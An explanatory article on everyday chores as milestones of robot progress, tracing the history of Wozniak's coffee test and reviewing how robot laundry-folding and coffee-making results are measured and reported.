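# Coffee, laundry and other household tasks as markers of robot progress

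## What milestone tasks are and how robots are taught and tested

People who follow robotics often judge its progress by whether a robot can do everyday tasks, such as making coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, folding whatever comes out of the dryer, or loading a dishwasher. A *milestone task* is an everyday task that people treat as a sign of general progress when a robot completes it. Someone who proposes coffee as a milestone assumes that no narrow trick would be enough, so a robot that could find the cups in a stranger's kitchen could also do many other tasks.

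A benchmark specifies the objects, the number of trials and the scoring, so that two laboratories can run the same test and compare their results. A milestone is usually a single sentence that specifies almost none of this. "Fold the laundry" leaves open which clothes to fold, how neatly they must be folded, how many tries the robot gets, and whether someone may untangle the pile first.

Laboratory tests can also have vague criteria for success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot got the ice into the sink, wavered above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them judged the attempt a failure, and the third judged it a success. They propose writing a long criterion beforehand, which requires the robot to pick up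 the cup, pour all the ice cubes into the sink, and put the cup back without tipping it over.

### Why chores and not sprints

The usual argument for using chores as milestones starts from Moravec's paradox. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for far longer than on abstract reasoning, so the older skills feel effortless to people but are hard to rebuild in a machine.

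Another, more practical explanation is a lack of data. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, points out that nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it fully into words. Language models learn from text on the web, which contains very little of this knowledge.

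In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls the paradox neither true nor useful. He argues that nobody has tested it and that the familiar examples come from a biased selection. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers leave these out because they don't find them interesting. Among the tasks that remain, the ones that are easy for people seem to be hard for machines, and vice versa. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012, and that a similar breakthrough in robotics could come without warning.

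This objection to using the paradox for forecasts seems right. It is a weaker objection to using chores as tests, because a chore can be demanding whether or not evolution explains why. But it does mean the case for chores has to rest on what they require of a robot.

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included both athletics and chores, so the two can be compared. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 2,056 robots took part in 51 events, 21 of them work scenarios in settings such as homes, hotels and factories. The sprint drew the most attention. Wai-keung Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box*, reports that the fastest robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, while Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, gives 9.39. Both times are faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. A year earlier, the winning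 robot took more than 20 seconds, according to Reuters' *China's robots show they can outrun humans*.

Fung and Roberts both argue that the duller events were more informative. Sprinting is difficult because a robot has to coordinate many joints and keep its balance, but the track is predictable. In Fung's example, a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve caught under another garment, and lifting one corner changes the shape of the rest. Roberts breaks down the dishwasher task in a similar way. The robot has to see the plate in whatever light the kitchen has, choose a grip and a force, and work out where the plate should go. He thinks the hardest part is recognising when something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

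The way engineers train athletic robots helps to explain the gap. In simulation, software can repeat a movement countless times in seconds. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that this training leads to what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot performs its routine superbly but cannot adapt when it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. A robot's human shape can also mislead viewers. Jonathan Hurst, cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, observed in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm merely looks cool, while a humanoid doing the same dance leads people to make misleading assumptions about what else it can do.

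The firefighting event was held in harder conditions outside the stadium, at a real fire brigade, where robots had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, shut three valves and put out a fire. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that three of the 12 teams that competed on the Sunday finished. One team's representative blamed rain and lighting that differed from what the team had simulated in the laboratory. The completion rate means little because this was one event on one wet day, but the cause the representative gave is what one would expect from Fan's gymnast.

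The household event was closer to a benchmark. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a contest for 38 teams, scored out of 300 points: 75 for tidying a living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. Partway through, a voice prompt told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then carry on. If a person intervened, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled and halved its score. A flawless remote-controlled run would therefore earn 150 points, the same as an autonomous run that earned half the available points.

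### How a robot learns a task

Most current systems for *manipulation* (handling objects, as opposed to walking or running) begin with demonstrations. A person controls the robot remotely (*teleoperation*) to fold a shirt or place a cup, while a computer records the camera images and the arm movements. Each recording also includes an instruction in words that states the goal, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes. The model then learns to predict the movements from the images and the instruction.

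Collecting such recordings is slow because someone has to perform each one. The Chinese firm AgiBot collects them in a 3,000-square-metre "data factory", which according to Hindustan Times includes a mock convenience store. Researchers also pool their recordings. Fung notes that the Open X-Embodiment project has combined more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot.

Engineers train a *robot foundation model* on pooled data from many robots and tasks, then adapt it to particular ones. The main kind today is the *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements. Developers usually build one from a model that has already been trained on other data. For π0, an early example from 2024, Physical Intelligence started with a model that had learned to connect images and text from the web, then trained it further on public robot data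 and the company's own recordings from eight kinds of robot. The model gets some knowledge of what a cup is and what "shelf" means from the web data, and learns the movements from the robot data.

*RL Token* (2026) builds on a later version, π0.6, and describes that model's two parts. One part encodes up to four camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The other starts from random noise and uses the encoded information to refine it, over several passes, into a sequence of 50 actions that covers one second of movement. Models of this kind learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

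The next step is *fine-tuning*, which means training the existing model further on examples of one task. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 on a set of household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, using under nine hours of new data for most of them. The robots completed the whole task in 52% of attempts on average. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that lacked the earlier robot training, and it never completed any task. This was the company's own test, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily, and it suggests that most of the skill came from the earlier training on other tasks. Fine-tuning also means that a robot shown doing a chore in a video may have had hours of practice at that chore.

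Some teams add *reinforcement learning* on the robot itself. The robot attempts the task, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to success. This helps most in the few moments when a millimetre's error can make the whole attempt fail. Unrestricted trial and error would be impractical on real hardware, so people step in and correct the robot as it practises. The method in *RL Token* learns from a shared dataset of the original model's behaviour, the learner's own attempts and these human corrections.

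*BEE* (2026) uses the corrections more selectively. It starts from the observation that people correct a robot consistently in some directions of movement and loosely in others. A separate model predicts the likely correction and its consistency, and the learner uses these predictions to limit what it tries, rather than copying the predicted correction. Success averaged 91.2% across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods with the same amount of practice data. Human help during training does not make a robot less autonomous in a later test, because *autonomous* means that the robot's own software does the task, with no person steering it while the test runs.

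### Ten attempts at putting a cup on a shelf

Suppose a laboratory asks a robot to put a cup on a shelf and divides the task into four steps: grasp the cup, lift it, carry it to the shelf, and set it down upright. The robot makes ten attempts. In six, it completes all four steps. In two, it carries the cup to the shelf but knocks it over, completing three steps. In one, it lifts the cup but drops it, completing two steps. In the remaining attempt, it fails to grasp the cup and completes none.

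The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task: six out of ten, or 60%. *Task progress* is the average share of steps completed, counting failed attempts:

(6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.80, or 80%.

Both numbers are correct, but a reader who mistakes the 80% for a success rate will think the robot is better than it is. Task progress is still useful. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested one system that flipped a pancake in all 23 of its runs but served it properly in only four, a success rate of 17%. The success rate alone would not show that the robot could flip the pancake reliably and that almost all of its trouble was in picking the pancake up afterward.

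An *intervention* is a moment when a person helps, corrects or resets the robot. If a robot succeeds in six of ten attempts, but in two of those six someone nudges the cup back within reach, it has succeeded by itself only four times. A careful account would give both the 60% overall success rate and the 40% rate without interventions.

*Transfer* is success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data. If the robot had practised with this cup and this shelf, the ten attempts do not measure transfer. To measure it, the laboratory would have to repeat the test in another kitchen, with a mug the robot had not seen before, and report that result separately.

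Ten attempts are also too few to measure a robot's success rate precisely. If the robot succeeds in six of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Longer chores are harder because each step is another chance to fail. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step chore only about 60% of the time, if the steps fail independently and it cannot recover from a mistake.

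### Five questions to ask of any claim

Most claims about milestone tasks reach the public as videos, and Steve Newman lists several reasons to distrust them in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, published in Second Thoughts. A video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle. Five questions cover most of what a viewer needs to know.

1. Was it autonomous? Film of a teleoperated robot can look just like film of an autonomous one, so the answer has to come from whoever ran the test. It should cover small rescues as well as outright steering.

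2. How often did it work? The answer needs the number of attempts as well as the percentage. What counts as good enough depends on the job: at 200 repetitions a day, a robot with a 95% success rate fails ten times daily.

3. How fast was it? Editing can hide slowness. Newman would not mind a household robot that took all night to fold the laundry, but a cook at that pace would be little use.

4. Were the objects and the room new? Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua that success rates can approach 100% in controlled settings and fall sharply once the object or the surroundings change. The change can be slight. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding system that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs; after someone reorganised the laboratory, the same system, from the same starting positions, failed eight times out of eight.

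5. Who checked? In the conventional arrangement, as *AutoEval* (2025) describes it, a person watches the whole test, resets the scene between attempts and scores each one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that this person should not be the one who recorded the demonstrations, since that person knows how to lay out the scene to suit the robot. When a test compares several systems, they would also keep the scorer from knowing which one is running. *AutoEval* hands the scoring to an image classifier and the resetting to a second robot program, though people still have to decide what the classifier should count as a success.

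## The coffee test

The coffee test is probably the best-known milestone task for robots. In its usual form, a robot enters an unfamiliar home, works out how to make coffee with whatever is there, and makes a cup. Writers often present it as a test of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. They usually credit Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, although Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the test only as "often attributed" to him.

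Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Two years later, other people turned his prediction into a test with detailed rules that most later versions leave out.

### From a remark to a test

Accounts date the test to either 2007 or 2010. The later date comes from a Fast Company piece, "Could a computer make a cup of coffee?", which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites as the source for a version set in an "average" American home. But the remark appeared earlier, in a PC World interview of July 19, 2007, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013). Four days later, Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quoted the interview at length and credited it to the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now. The PC World article is presumably the English version.

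The interviewer asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming. Wozniak replied that it was, but very slowly. Each robot would do one thing well, he said, "but we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never."

Wozniak's reason was that a person first needs 10 or 20 years of living to learn what the task requires. A robot would have to walk to a house, open the door, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen, and pick out something that might be a coffee machine. The passages that Charcoal Design quotes don't include the word "unfamiliar", but the wrong turn makes it plain that the robot doesn't know the house. He also thought that nobody could program all this and that the robot would have to learn it by watching people make coffee.

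Charcoal Design objected that he was confusing learning with problem-solving. People who visit a new friend don't need 20 years to find the kitchen. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without learning the game as he had, because its programmers did the learning and wrote the results into the program. On this view, the same approach works for any task that people fully understand in advance.

Kitchens fail that last condition because nobody has managed to write down how to handle every cupboard, lid and bag of beans. Wozniak's "never" looks wrong now, but he was more accurate about the method, since several of the most prominent recent coffee-making robots learned from recordings of people.

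The test dates from October 2009, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel held a workshop at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap to AGI. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but that no hand-coded program could. One of them proposed "the Wozniak Test" and described it soon afterwards in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The proposer was probably J. Storrs Hall, since he is the only coauthor of the workshop's later article who listed a Foresight address. So Goertzel, who is often associated with the test, seems to have spread the idea rather than come up with it.

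The workshop's rules require much more than the popular version. The robot starts outside the door of a typical house or apartment. It rings or knocks, explains itself to the householder, and enters when invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot then finds the kitchen, supplies and equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste, and serves it in another room. It may ask the householder questions, but nobody may physically help it.

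Over the next few years the rules got shorter and the claims for the test got bigger. The Foresight write-up described it as a *pons asinorum*, an old name for a theorem in Euclid that stops weak students from going further. On that reading, coffee is an early obstacle, and a robot that fails isn't ready for harder things. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, kept the rules almost word for word but promoted the task to a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI". (In the Turing test, a machine passes if judges who converse with it take it for a person.)

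MIRI then listed the coffee test as a possible operational definition of AGI, using a one-sentence version from Goertzel and colleagues. In it, the robot goes into an average American house, identifies the coffee machine, figures out the buttons and finds the coffee in the cabinet. This version omits the householder, the doorbell, the serving and the ban on physical help.

Wozniak himself softened his position. *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (Weber, 2015) reports that at a trade show in Chicago, Wozniak challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee. He suggested it as a goal for some 15-year-old inventor. This is easier than the workshop's test because a team could prepare for one known house, but harder because the coffee has to be perfect.

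### The steps and the gaps in the wording

The table divides the task into six steps. The abilities come mostly from the workshop's description and from example tasks that Adams and colleagues list.

| Step | What the robot needs to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the home | Find the bell or knock, explain itself, notice if it has the wrong door or nobody is in | Whether this step counts at all, since short versions begin indoors |
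| Find the kitchen | Move through rooms without hitting people, furniture or pets; follow a pointing hand | Whether the robot may have a floor plan |
| Find the machine, coffee, water and mug | Recognise objects it has not seen, open cupboards, guess where people keep things | Whether someone may lay things out beforehand |
| Work out the controls | Connect buttons, lids and levers with what they do | Which kinds of coffee maker count |
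| Make the coffee | Scoop, pour and press with suitable force, and notice mistakes | How good the coffee has to be |
| Serve it | Carry a full cup to a person in another room | Whether this step counts, since short versions end at the machine |

Several methods count as making coffee, and the choice of coffee maker probably affects the difficulty most. With a pod machine, the robot drops in a capsule, shuts the lid and presses a button. With a manual espresso machine, it has to fill a small metal basket with ground coffee, press the grounds flat, and twist the basket's handle into the machine with some force. In a house with only a kettle and a jar of instant coffee, there may be almost no controls to operate, but the robot has to pour boiling water.

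Adams and colleagues also want the robot to cope with incomplete equipment. In their example, a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator does not. To know this, the robot needs some understanding of how each device works, or enough experience with both to notice the difference.

The next gap concerns help from the householder. A robot that may ask questions can ask where the coffee is, which removes much of the searching. That seems fair, since a human guest would ask too. In 2009, understanding the answer was a serious obstacle, and the workshop's list of missing abilities includes both speech recognition and language understanding. Language models have since made this far easier, so a robot that takes the test today can rely on the householder much more than the people who wrote the rules could have expected.

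Nobody set a time limit either. A robot that took three hours over one cup would break no rule.

The workshop's rules describe a single visit, but the test's proposer evidently had a success rate in mind, because he compared the robot with a 10-year-old child. He guessed that after a week of watching and practising in various homes, the child could make coffee in the vast majority of homes. One successful visit would be weak evidence that a robot could do the same. If "the vast majority" means more than nine homes in ten, showing this with 95% confidence would take 29 successes in a row in randomly chosen homes. A robot that succeeds in exactly 90% of homes would succeed in 28 in a row about 5.2% of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052), and in 29 about 4.7% of the time.

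The article that published the rules also gives a good reason not to leave them this loose. Adams and colleagues warn that if researchers don't specify the task and environment well, they may produce a convincing demonstration that others can hardly reproduce or compare with their own work. They say each task should have a performance measure, numerical where possible. But they were proposing a research roadmap, not a contest, and left the measures for later.

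### Whether making coffee takes general intelligence

The original case for the test was partly economic. In Foresight Institute's account, engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but if they only wanted coffee, it would be much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. They might be able to compile a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but scripting movements for each one would not be feasible because kitchens, containers and counters vary so much. The only affordable approach would therefore be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. Adams and colleagues concluded that cheating on the test would be extremely difficult.

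The remark about building in a coffee maker was a joke, but the loophole was real. A commenter on *the problem with the current state of agi definitions*, a LessWrong forum post, closed it by explicitly requiring the robot to use the home's own machine and not carry one inside itself.

The test now has a larger loophole, because companies pay people to make thousands of recordings of chores. A company could record coffee-making in many kitchens, covering the common machines, and fine-tune a model on the recordings. Its robot might then pass the test in most homes without being able to do much else. That would show transfer to new rooms and objects, but not to new chores, which is what passing was supposed to show under the 2009 argument.

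Some evidence counts against this worry. Physical Intelligence's fine-tuned robots owed most of their skill to earlier training on other tasks, so even a coffee specialist would probably depend on broad training. A pass would then be indirect evidence about that training, but someone would have to test the same robot on other chores to confirm it.

MIRI gives two precedents for caution about such tests. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but chess machines succeeded without reaching it. The self-driving car is a closer comparison to a coffee robot because it also has to deal with the physical world. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken a car like Google's as a sign of AGI, but Google relied on what MIRI calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road, ramp and parking lot in the country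 in advance. A coffee robot that relied on recordings of thousands of kitchens would be using a similar shortcut.

*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) argues that people presumably need intelligence to make coffee, so a machine that makes it shows some intelligence, but not necessarily general intelligence. The test's supporters conceded something similar. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* treats making coffee as a special case of AI researcher Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample list of jobs includes "Maid and Housekeeping Cleaner", and making coffee in a stranger's home is only a small part of that job, so it seems too narrow to define general intelligence.

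The more modest claim, that a narrow robot would find the coffee test hard to pass, is easier to defend. It would be easier still to defend if the householder chose the chore after the robot arrived, so that no team could train for coffee alone.

### What robots have done so far

If the standard is only that a robot makes a cup of coffee, Wozniak's prediction failed years ago. Cafe X opened a robotic coffee bar in San Francisco in 2017, and other firms run similar kiosks. In these kiosks, an arm works from a fixed position beside machines the engineers chose, and the cups are always in the same place. The arm follows programmed movements and doesn't have to search for anything. But Wozniak also described a wrong turn, a kitchen and a coffee machine that might be there, and a kiosk robot doesn't have to deal with any of these.

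The more recent demonstrations differ mainly in which steps they include. Most of them start at the machine.

In January 2024 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, released a video of its Figure 01 operating a Keurig pod machine. The company said the robot had learned from about ten hours of video of people making coffee. Its neural networks turned camera images directly into movements, with no script for this machine. This is surprisingly close to Wozniak's idea of learning by watching. The task was otherwise easy, with one counter and one of the simplest coffee machines, and a short clip cannot show how often the robot succeeds. The demonstration covers the fifth step in the table and perhaps some of the fourth, although a robot that has learned one machine from examples has not had to work out its controls.

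Making espresso takes more dexterity. Sunday, another Californian company, introduced a wheeled home robot called Memo in November 2025 and showed it preparing an espresso, including pressing the grounds and locking the handle into the machine. Sunday collects its training data without teleoperation, from people who wear instrumented gloves while doing chores in their own homes, and says it has recordings from more than 500 households. A robot would need this variety for the coffee test. But the espresso appeared in a launch video, which is weak evidence of reliability, and using one machine doesn't show how well Memo would handle an unfamiliar one.

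The best evidence on reliability also dates from November 2025. Physical Intelligence trained a model called π\*0.6 with demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own practice, then used it to run two stationary arms that made drinks at a professional espresso machine for 13 hours. The company reported a success rate above 90% on the espresso task and said that learning from practice had more than doubled successful runs per hour on some of its hardest tasks. This is much stronger evidence than a single clip, although the company did its own testing.

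The result also covers only one machine. The robot had practised the task on this equipment, and the arms could not have searched another room for a mug. Under the workshop's rules, π\*0.6 did the fifth step very well and did not attempt most of the others. The 13 hours would matter a great deal to an espresso bar, but making one cup in each of 13 unfamiliar kitchens would have been more informative for the coffee test.

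In 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh published ELLMER, a system that came closer to handling the search. A language model interprets a spoken request and writes instructions for a robotic arm, using a library of basic example movements that the researchers had to supply. The arm could open a drawer to get a mug, spoon out coffee and pour hot water. Cameras and a force sensor let it adjust as it worked, including when something moved, but it could reach only what was around it. ELLMER therefore covers part of the third step as well as the fifth, using a kettle, but it does not travel through a house.

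*Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* (Ackerman, 2013) describes a Stanford University project in which Anthony Pratkanis, Adam Eric Leeper and Kenneth Salisbury had a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, travel autonomously to a coffee shop and bring back a cup. A person made the coffee, so the PR2 did roughly the parts of the test that the espresso robots skip, in a building its programmers knew. Ackerman argues that projects that look like mere fun can still solve problems robots face outside the laboratory.

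*Being-0* (2025) combines the two halves, though only in a laboratory. A humanoid robot carries a cup to a coffee machine, puts it in place and moves on to choosing a drink on the machine's touchscreen. After each step, a model that handles images and language writes a short note on what the robot has finished and what it should do next. In one note, the model writes that the cup is in position but the robot still has to get the coffee. These notes matter for the test because the robot has to notice whether a step worked before it starts the next. But they give the robot's location as the "Robot Laboratory Room", where the machine is already close by, so they don't show the robot searching a stranger's home.

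Robots have done parts of the coffee test separately, but this does not necessarily mean that the test is nearly passed or that the parts only need to be combined. Different robots have crossed buildings, opened drawers, operated coffee machines and delivered cups. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence also showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in its training data.

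But Adams and colleagues expected robots to gain the separate abilities first. They thought the major advance would be to coordinate all of them in pursuit of one goal, in a place where nobody had set up the task and the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". Even if a robot succeeded at each step 95% of the time, which is generous for a new house, it would complete all six steps in only about 74% of visits, assuming the steps fail independently. A stranger's kitchen is also a much bigger change than the reorganised laboratory where the shirt-folding system failed.

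As of early October 2026, no team appears to have published an attempt under the workshop's rules, or even a series of coffee-making trials in homes new to the robot. The household contest at the Beijing games in August did not include making coffee. In July, *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), a commentary for investors, still treated it as an open question whether a robot could make a cup of coffee.

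The newest published version of the task is "Prepare coffee and pastry", from *RobotAgentBench*, a set of robot tasks published in October 2026. It suggests what researchers currently consider a reasonable challenge. The cup and the beans are already at the coffee machine. The robot puts the cup under the outlet, pours in the beans, sets the bag back down, operates the machine and takes the cup. For the pastry, it loads an air fryer and takes the pastry out again without heating it. These precise conditions make the task a benchmark, which the coffee test has never been. They also mean that the robot doesn't have to come in through the front door, find the kitchen and the cupboards, or take the coffee to a person waiting in another room.

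## Folding laundry

Researchers have tested robots on laundry far more thoroughly than on coffee. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels in 2010, and in July 2026 a company published results from 785 attempts in homes that were new to its robot. But "laundry" can mean anything from folding identical napkins to washing, drying, folding and putting away a family's clothes, so a high success rate on one task can be weak evidence that a robot can do another.

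### Why cloth is hard

Cloth has no fixed shape, unlike a mug, whose rim a robot can locate once it has found the handle. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) lists three difficulties: a garment can lie in a vast number of arrangements, some parts cover others, and it moves in complicated ways.

Much of the difficulty comes from the parts of the cloth that are hidden. To fold a t-shirt, a robot has to grip it at particular points, such as a shoulder and the bottom hem. In a crumpled shirt these points may be underneath, and a visible edge may be a hem, a sleeve or just a crease. The robot has to move the shirt to find out, which again changes which parts are visible.

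In *Lessons from a Laundry-Folding Robot*, the journalist Joanna Stern describes watching a robot fold laundry in her basement in the summer of 2025. A start-up called 7X Robotics set up two cheap robot arms there, run by a laptop. The robot folded only t-shirts. It spent two to three minutes on each one, taking it from a basket, dropping it on a table, flattening it and folding it. Flattening took most of that time, because every shirt landed differently and the model had to identify the collar and sleeves. Once the shirt lay flat, the robot folded it easily.

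Physical Intelligence draws the same distinction. A robot can sometimes fold a flat t-shirt by repeating a fixed set of movements, but this fails on a tangled pile because every pile is different. So the first thing to check in a folding video is whether the clothes start flat or crumpled.

Fabrics also differ in weight and stretch. Knowable Magazine's *Why robots can't fold laundry* points out that people can judge these differences by eye. A robot may have to handle a pair of jeans before it can tell that they need more force than a blouse. Grippers for fabric are also hard to design because its dimensions change with every move.

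Many earlier systems searched the camera image for corners and wrinkles and used them to plan each grip. Newer systems mostly skip this step. According to Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, the company's humanoid traces edges with a thumb, pinches corners and untangles towels without an explicit model of the towel's shape, because such models are brittle and unreliable.

### Why companies start with folding

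Still, many companies have chosen laundry as a first chore. 0dev's *Why Billion-Dollar Robotics Startups Are Focusing on Folding Clothes* lists Figure, Sunday, Weave Robotics and 1X among them, and explains the choice mainly by the low risk. A company can test its robot and collect data in a cluttered home before it tries anything more dangerous. *Where are all the robots* similarly argues that a laundry robot can do little damage and can move as slowly as it needs to.

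A robot can fix most folding mistakes by shaking the garment out and starting again. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) contrast this kind of chore with cooking, where timing makes errors irreversible. They would accept a folding robot that is up to ten times slower than a person, because its owner can do something else while it works.

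Folding also takes little force and not much precision. Cloth is light, and it gives way when a gripper pushes it slightly wrong. In the tests described in Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), graders marked a fold down for misalignment only if matching edges were more than two inches apart. A much smaller error would keep a robot from getting a key into a lock.

Folding is also easier to practise than most chores because the robot can reset the task itself. After most chores, a person has to restore the scene before the robot can try again, for instance by dirtying the pan. Avigal and colleagues' robot could crumple its own shirt by gripping it at a random point, lifting it and dropping it. It collected 2,200 practice actions in 16 hours this way, and people spent only about four hours labelling examples.

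*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the system that won the simulation round of the LeHome Challenge, a garment-folding competition. The organisers' demonstrations contained no failures, so a model that copied them learned nothing about recovering from one. Larchenko tried steering the robot out of failed folds for a few seconds and then handing back control, but this did not help much in simulation. The robot became better at folding a garment cleanly on the first try than at recovering from a failed fold.

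### Towels, napkins and t-shirts, 2010 to 2025

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at Berkeley published results from a PR2, the type of robot that later fetched coffee at Stanford. The Berkeley robot picked up a crumpled towel, used several camera views to find the corners, and folded it. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels it had not seen before. Folding a towel took about 20 minutes, and Abbeel eventually cut this to a minute and a half, according to Michigan Public's *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* (2022).

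Success rates alone don't show how much robots have improved since that perfect score. Many later systems succeed less often, but they are much faster and can fold items other than towels.

SpeedFolding, a 2022 system from Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, folded a shirt on a table using two robot arms and an overhead camera. A neural network used each camera image to choose a move and two places to grip. The arms could fling the shirt out flat, drag it to pull out wrinkles, or pick up one part and lay it elsewhere. They repeated this until the system rated the shirt smooth enough, then folded it along lines the user had specified.

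The researchers trained the system on a single t-shirt and ran 15 trials of each test. It folded that shirt 14 times, averaging 109 seconds per successful fold, and a t-shirt of a different colour and stiffness 12 times, averaging 141 seconds. It folded a towel 13 times, in just under a minute, but only after the researchers added 20 pictures of smooth towels to the training data, because it had learned what "smooth" looked like only for a shirt. The "two-second" t-shirt fold that people learn from the internet worked 8 times out of 15.

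Fifteen trials are too few to distinguish between most of these results. For 14 successes out of 15, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%, and the gap between the familiar t-shirt and the new one is only two folds. The researchers also left out runs that ended early because the software could not plan a movement, although a household would count those as failures.

Other companies had tried purpose-built machines. In 2019 FoldiMate showed a prototype with an estimated price of $980. The company said it could fold about 25 items in under five minutes, though not socks or sheets. By late 2022 FoldiMate's website was down. Michigan Public reports that its only competitor, a Japanese company, had filed for bankruptcy.

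In October 2024 Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0 to do more of the chore. In one uncut video, a mobile robot autonomously unloads a dryer, brings the clothes to a table and folds them into a stack, using a single model. This was much harder than folding one shirt on a table, because the clothes were tangled together. But the video shows a single run, and when Physical Intelligence compared π0 with other models on a set of tasks, it reported task progress and not success rates.

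Dyna Robotics, another Californian start-up, concentrated on reliability instead. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes a 24-hour run in which two arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. They folded more than 850 with a success rate of 99.4%, which would mean about five failures. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) reported "more than 700" napkins, with the same success rate and no human intervention. All these figures come from the company's own test.

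Dyna also put the robot's speed at 60% of a person's, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 850 napkins in 24 hours. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so the 60% figure implies that a person would take about a minute, and most people are surely faster. The figure may describe only the folding movements, not the whole cycle.

Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robots have since folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. heise online adds that the robots run up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and similar businesses. This commercial work is better evidence of usefulness than a laboratory trial, since the clients had a reason to complain about bad folds. The pass rate does not show how much help the robots needed, because someone could have corrected a fold before the quality check.

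Shirts are a harder test of the same approach. An improved version of Dyna's model folds shirts of various fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour. SpeedFolding's fastest method reached 41 an hour in 2022, but on one familiar shirt whose measurements the researchers had supplied. In the three years between these results, robots apparently improved more in the variety of shirts they could fold than in speed.

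### Results by garment

Physical Intelligence's results from November 2025 show how much a success rate depends on the clothes. *π\*0.6* (2025), the paper on the model that also made espresso, describes several laundry tests on a pair of fixed arms. In the easiest practical test, the robot has 200 seconds to take a t-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it. A harder version covers 11 kinds of item, including jeans, sweaters, socks and underwear, and allows 500 seconds for each.

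Rivière and Denain give Physical Intelligence's success rates as 95% on t-shirts and shorts and 75% on "harder items like jeans". The second figure seems to come from the 11-item test. The company trained the model on all 11 kinds of item but measured its success on only one, a button-up shirt, which it considered among the most difficult. If so, the mention of jeans is misleading, because the 75% is for shirts. How well the robot folds jeans can be judged only from the videos.

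The paper's highest laundry score comes from its narrowest test. The robot had to fold one orange t-shirt, always from the same flat starting position, and finish with the collar facing up. After two rounds of practice, with 600 attempts in each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers designed the test to find out whether practice could remove a specific recurring error, folding the shirt with the collar down, and it did. Still, this result is less impressive than 95% on crumpled clothes from a basket.

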